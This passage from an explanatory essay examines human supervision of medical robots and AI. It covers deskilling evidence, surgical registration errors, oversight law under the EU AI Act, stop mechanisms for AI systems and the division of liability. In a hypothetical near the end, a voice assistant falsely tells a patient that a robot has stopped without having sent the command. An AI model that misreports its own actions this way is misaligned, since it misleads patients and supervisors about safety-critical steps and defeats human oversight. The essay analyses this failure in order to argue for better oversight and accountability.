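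A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, in one phase before they had the software, one with it and one after its removal. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

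| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. The trial could have missed a modest loss because some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and because beginners tend to improve over two years anyway.

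Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be a habit of relying on the software that fades once the software is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up a machine more than it would the nurse with three robots, because she has to catch errors while she still relies on the robots.

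### Errors a surgeon cannot see

Even an attentive supervisor cannot catch an invisible error. Before a robot can cut bone or place a spinal screw from a scan, the system has to match the scan to the patient's body, a step called registration. If the match is off by 3 millimetres, the instrument will be off by 3 millimetres too, while the plan on the screen still looks correct.

Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) reviewed how surgeons verify such systems in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*. They report that current robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking that the registration is valid, so a registration error reaches the patient unless someone detects it. Automatic checks have had limited success, and one method failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application its developers built it for.

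People do not reliably catch registration errors. In the team's earlier work on spine surgery, users who viewed displays comparing flat X-ray images with a three-dimensional scan could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to be a dependable check. A study of the pelvis had similar results. Surgeons have done better with augmented reality, which overlays the virtual anatomy on their view of the patient in three dimensions. Other researchers have mapped how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field, so that surgeons can see where to trust it.

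The review covers many other aids, including previews of the robot's movements and robots that reduce their own autonomy when they are uncertain. Cho, Zou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers have thought much less about verification than about autonomy, while surgeons keep full legal and ethical responsibility for the result. A surgeon's approval of a plan is valuable when she can see what is wrong with it, but if the registration is off, she may approve a plan that only looks right.

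### What injury reports can and cannot count

Hospitals would ideally take the figures for the model from real operations, but the largest American record of harm from surgical robots cannot provide them. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 14 years of reports to the FDA about these machines. The reports included deaths and injuries, though most described device malfunctions.

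Incident reports to the FDA help identify what can go wrong, such as a broken instrument or a system that shuts down during an operation, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Many incidents never reach the FDA, reports are often incomplete, and a report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it. The database also does not count operations that went well. If reports double from 100 to 200 a year while operations rise from 10,000 to 40,000, the reported rate halves from 1% to 0.5%.

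Surgeons continuously controlled most of the robots in those years, so we can learn little from the reports about people who supervise. The reports also omit most errors that someone caught in time, and a hospital needs records of those errors to know whether supervision works.

*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard way to report adverse events in robotic surgery. For a supervised robot, a useful report would also record whether the robot or the supervisor had control, whether the robot raised an alert, and when the supervisor noticed and acted. Reporting near misses in the same format would let a hospital estimate both chances in the model, at least roughly.

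### Whether a duty to supervise does any good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security, allow agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm beforehand and produce evidence that people can oversee it properly.

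Defenders of oversight reply that people fail because of poor interfaces, poor training and heavy workloads, which a hospital or manufacturer can improve. Some evidence supports them. KAUST reports that a structured course on AI raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial. The supervisor of the kidney robot, who rejected 20 planned cuts, had a specific question to answer, evidence in front of her and a robot that waited for her reply.

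But training and better displays do not always help supervisors catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore ChatGPT, and they still did worse when its advice was flawed. Better displays were not enough for checking registration against X-rays.

Green was writing about governments, whose officials may never learn that a decision was wrong. A surgeon sees bleeding at once, so some medical errors are much easier to catch. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues propose adjusting the surgeon's supervision duties to the robot's level of autonomy and to the tissue, since rigid bone is more predictable than soft organs. They also accept that in some emergencies a robot may have to act for the patient's benefit without human control.

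Green and his critics could settle much of their disagreement about a particular machine by testing it. A manufacturer could plant 50 errors in a long series of simulated procedures, without telling the supervisors when to expect them. If the supervisors notice 35 and act in time on 21, supervision prevents 42% of the harm, as in the model. If they notice only five, the manufacturer should make the machine itself prevent such errors. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices already recommends test results where safety depends on the user spotting a danger, so Green's demand for evidence is less radical in medicine than it may be in government.

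### What European and American law require

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

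The requirement of a safe state suits a medical robot well, but the requirement on automation bias looks weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had learned how to evaluate a language model's output, and that was not enough to prevent automation bias. A manufacturer that only adds a warning to the manual would do little to help the supervisor notice an error.

Article 14 does not yet bind medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

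The Act adds to European device law without replacing it. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before it goes on sale. That body can check both sets of requirements together. Until August 2028, device law still requires manufacturers to reduce risks, including the risk of people using the device wrongly.

Some automated devices may not come under Article 14. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. A pump that follows dosing rules written entirely by engineers may not meet that definition, even though it doses a patient overnight while they sleep. A chatbot clearly meets the definition, but whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose.

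The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. The FDA reviews individual devices and can attach conditions, such as the limit of three Alettas per supervisor. Its advice on handovers in closed-loop devices is not binding. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a framework the agency proposed in 2019 for medical software that learns from data. The framework ranks software by how much a treatment decision depends on it and how serious the patient's condition is. Software with a higher rank gets stricter review and monitoring.

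Neither system of law can guarantee that the supervisor is paying attention. The FDA can require a trained person to be available, but the clinic decides whether that person has other duties at the same time, such as answering the phone.

### The law of stopping

On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past him and the marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later. Perez (2026) uses the case in *The Law of Stop* to argue that a stop button is not enough, and that the law must also settle who may stop a machine, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts.

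The escalator is his simplest example, because the danger was visible and anyone had the authority to act. A visitor beside a blood-drawing robot may still assume that only staff may touch the stop button. A sign reading "Anyone may press this" would cost almost nothing.

Perez examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and analysed 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, he found that informational, economic and societal harms usually involved a lack of legal authority or of an institution to exercise it. For physical harms and AI agents, the technical ability to stop the system was usually missing, so engineering a way to stop it is the first priority for machines that touch patients.

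Two language models from different laboratories independently coded the incidents under a protocol Perez had set in advance. Using two models guards against errors peculiar to one of them, but both may make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent human experts would be.

The 80% figure also does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail, because a successful early stop usually leaves no harm to record. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dangerous events, people stop 600 in time, and these never become incidents. The other 400 cause harm, and people stop 80 of them late and 320 not at all. A researcher looking only at the incidents would find no stop in 80% of them, although only 320 of the 1,000 events, or 32%, were never stopped.

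Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve afterwards or when operation may resume. The gap on resuming operation matters in a clinic, where a restart needs its own checks.

Medical machines are somewhat better covered than that count suggests, because device law and engineering standards also deal with emergency stops. But those rules were developed for a single machine with a button. If a patient's command passes through a phone, an assistant and a hospital network before it reaches the robot, halting one of them may leave the others running. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop at every point where such a system can be halted, along with safeguards for when a stop fails.

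### Who may have to pay

When a surgeon controls every movement of a robot, Ficuciello and colleagues see no substantial new problem of responsibility. It becomes harder to decide who is responsible when the robot chooses or carries out a step itself. Hashimoto and colleagues set out how liability may fall on clinicians, hospitals and developers, though they caution that courts have decided few cases on surgical AI. The same reasoning extends to the company behind a talking assistant:

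| Party | What it controls | When it may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other supervisor | Approving, overriding and stopping | Following an error that a reasonably careful colleague would have recognised |
| Hospital or clinic | Choice of system, staffing, training and monitoring | Using an unsuitable system, or failing to update or withdraw a poor one |
| Manufacturer | Design, testing, instructions and warnings | Selling a defective or badly tested product, or failing to warn of known limits |
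| Assistant provider | How speech becomes commands, and the uses it promotes | Much as for a manufacturer, if it supplied the assistant for this use |

Surgeons generally accept final responsibility for the patient. Courts have tended to agree, holding doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software without checking critical information. Rejecting an AI system's advice may not protect a doctor either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public which suggested that clinicians who rejected an AI recommendation to depart from standard care were no safer from liability if the patient came to harm.

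The liability of an assistant's provider is the least settled. If a company sells its assistant to control medical robots, its liability looks much like that of any other device manufacturer. If a clinic connects a general chatbot whose terms exclude medical use, the clinic probably bears more of the responsibility. In the EU, a revised product liability directive that applies from December 2026 expressly treats software as a product, which should make claims against software companies easier.

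A patient might say "stop" just before the needle goes in, and the assistant might reply that the robot has stopped without ever sending the command. If the needle then injures a nerve while the nurse is looking at chair 3, the manufacturer may be liable for letting a stop command depend on a chatbot, the assistant's provider for software that falsely confirmed the stop, and the clinic for buying the combination without testing it. Each can blame the other two, and Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that liability is especially hard to assign when harm comes from the interaction of parts that different organisations manage.

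The nurse should have a good defence, since no reasonably careful person watching three robots in turn could have halted a needle in about a second. But she is the easiest person to blame. Her name is on the rota and in the log as the supervisor, and the manual requires the supervisor to remain attentive. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Even if the clinic pays the damages, as employers usually do, she could lose her job after an inquiry.

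Defenders of the arrangement fairly argue that somebody has to be responsible for the patient, and that a supervisor with no liability might pay even less attention. That justifies holding her to account for what she could have done, such as responding to an alert or refusing to start an obviously faulty robot, but not for an error she could not see or had no time to stop. Blaming her for such an error also gives the company that could fix the design less reason to do so.

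Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose that the parties agree on their responsibilities in advance through standard "Robo-Terms". They take the idea from Incoterms, the trade terms that set which party bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. For the blood draw, such terms could make the manufacturer responsible for needle depth, the clinic for the number of robots per nurse, and the nurse for answering alerts within a time that tests have shown to be realistic.

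Contracts can also make the division of risk less fair. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that suppliers may pass the risk on through disclaimers and indemnity clauses, which oblige the hospital to cover the supplier's losses. A small clinic may have little power to refuse. The patient has signed none of these contracts, so her claim should not depend on how they divide the risk.
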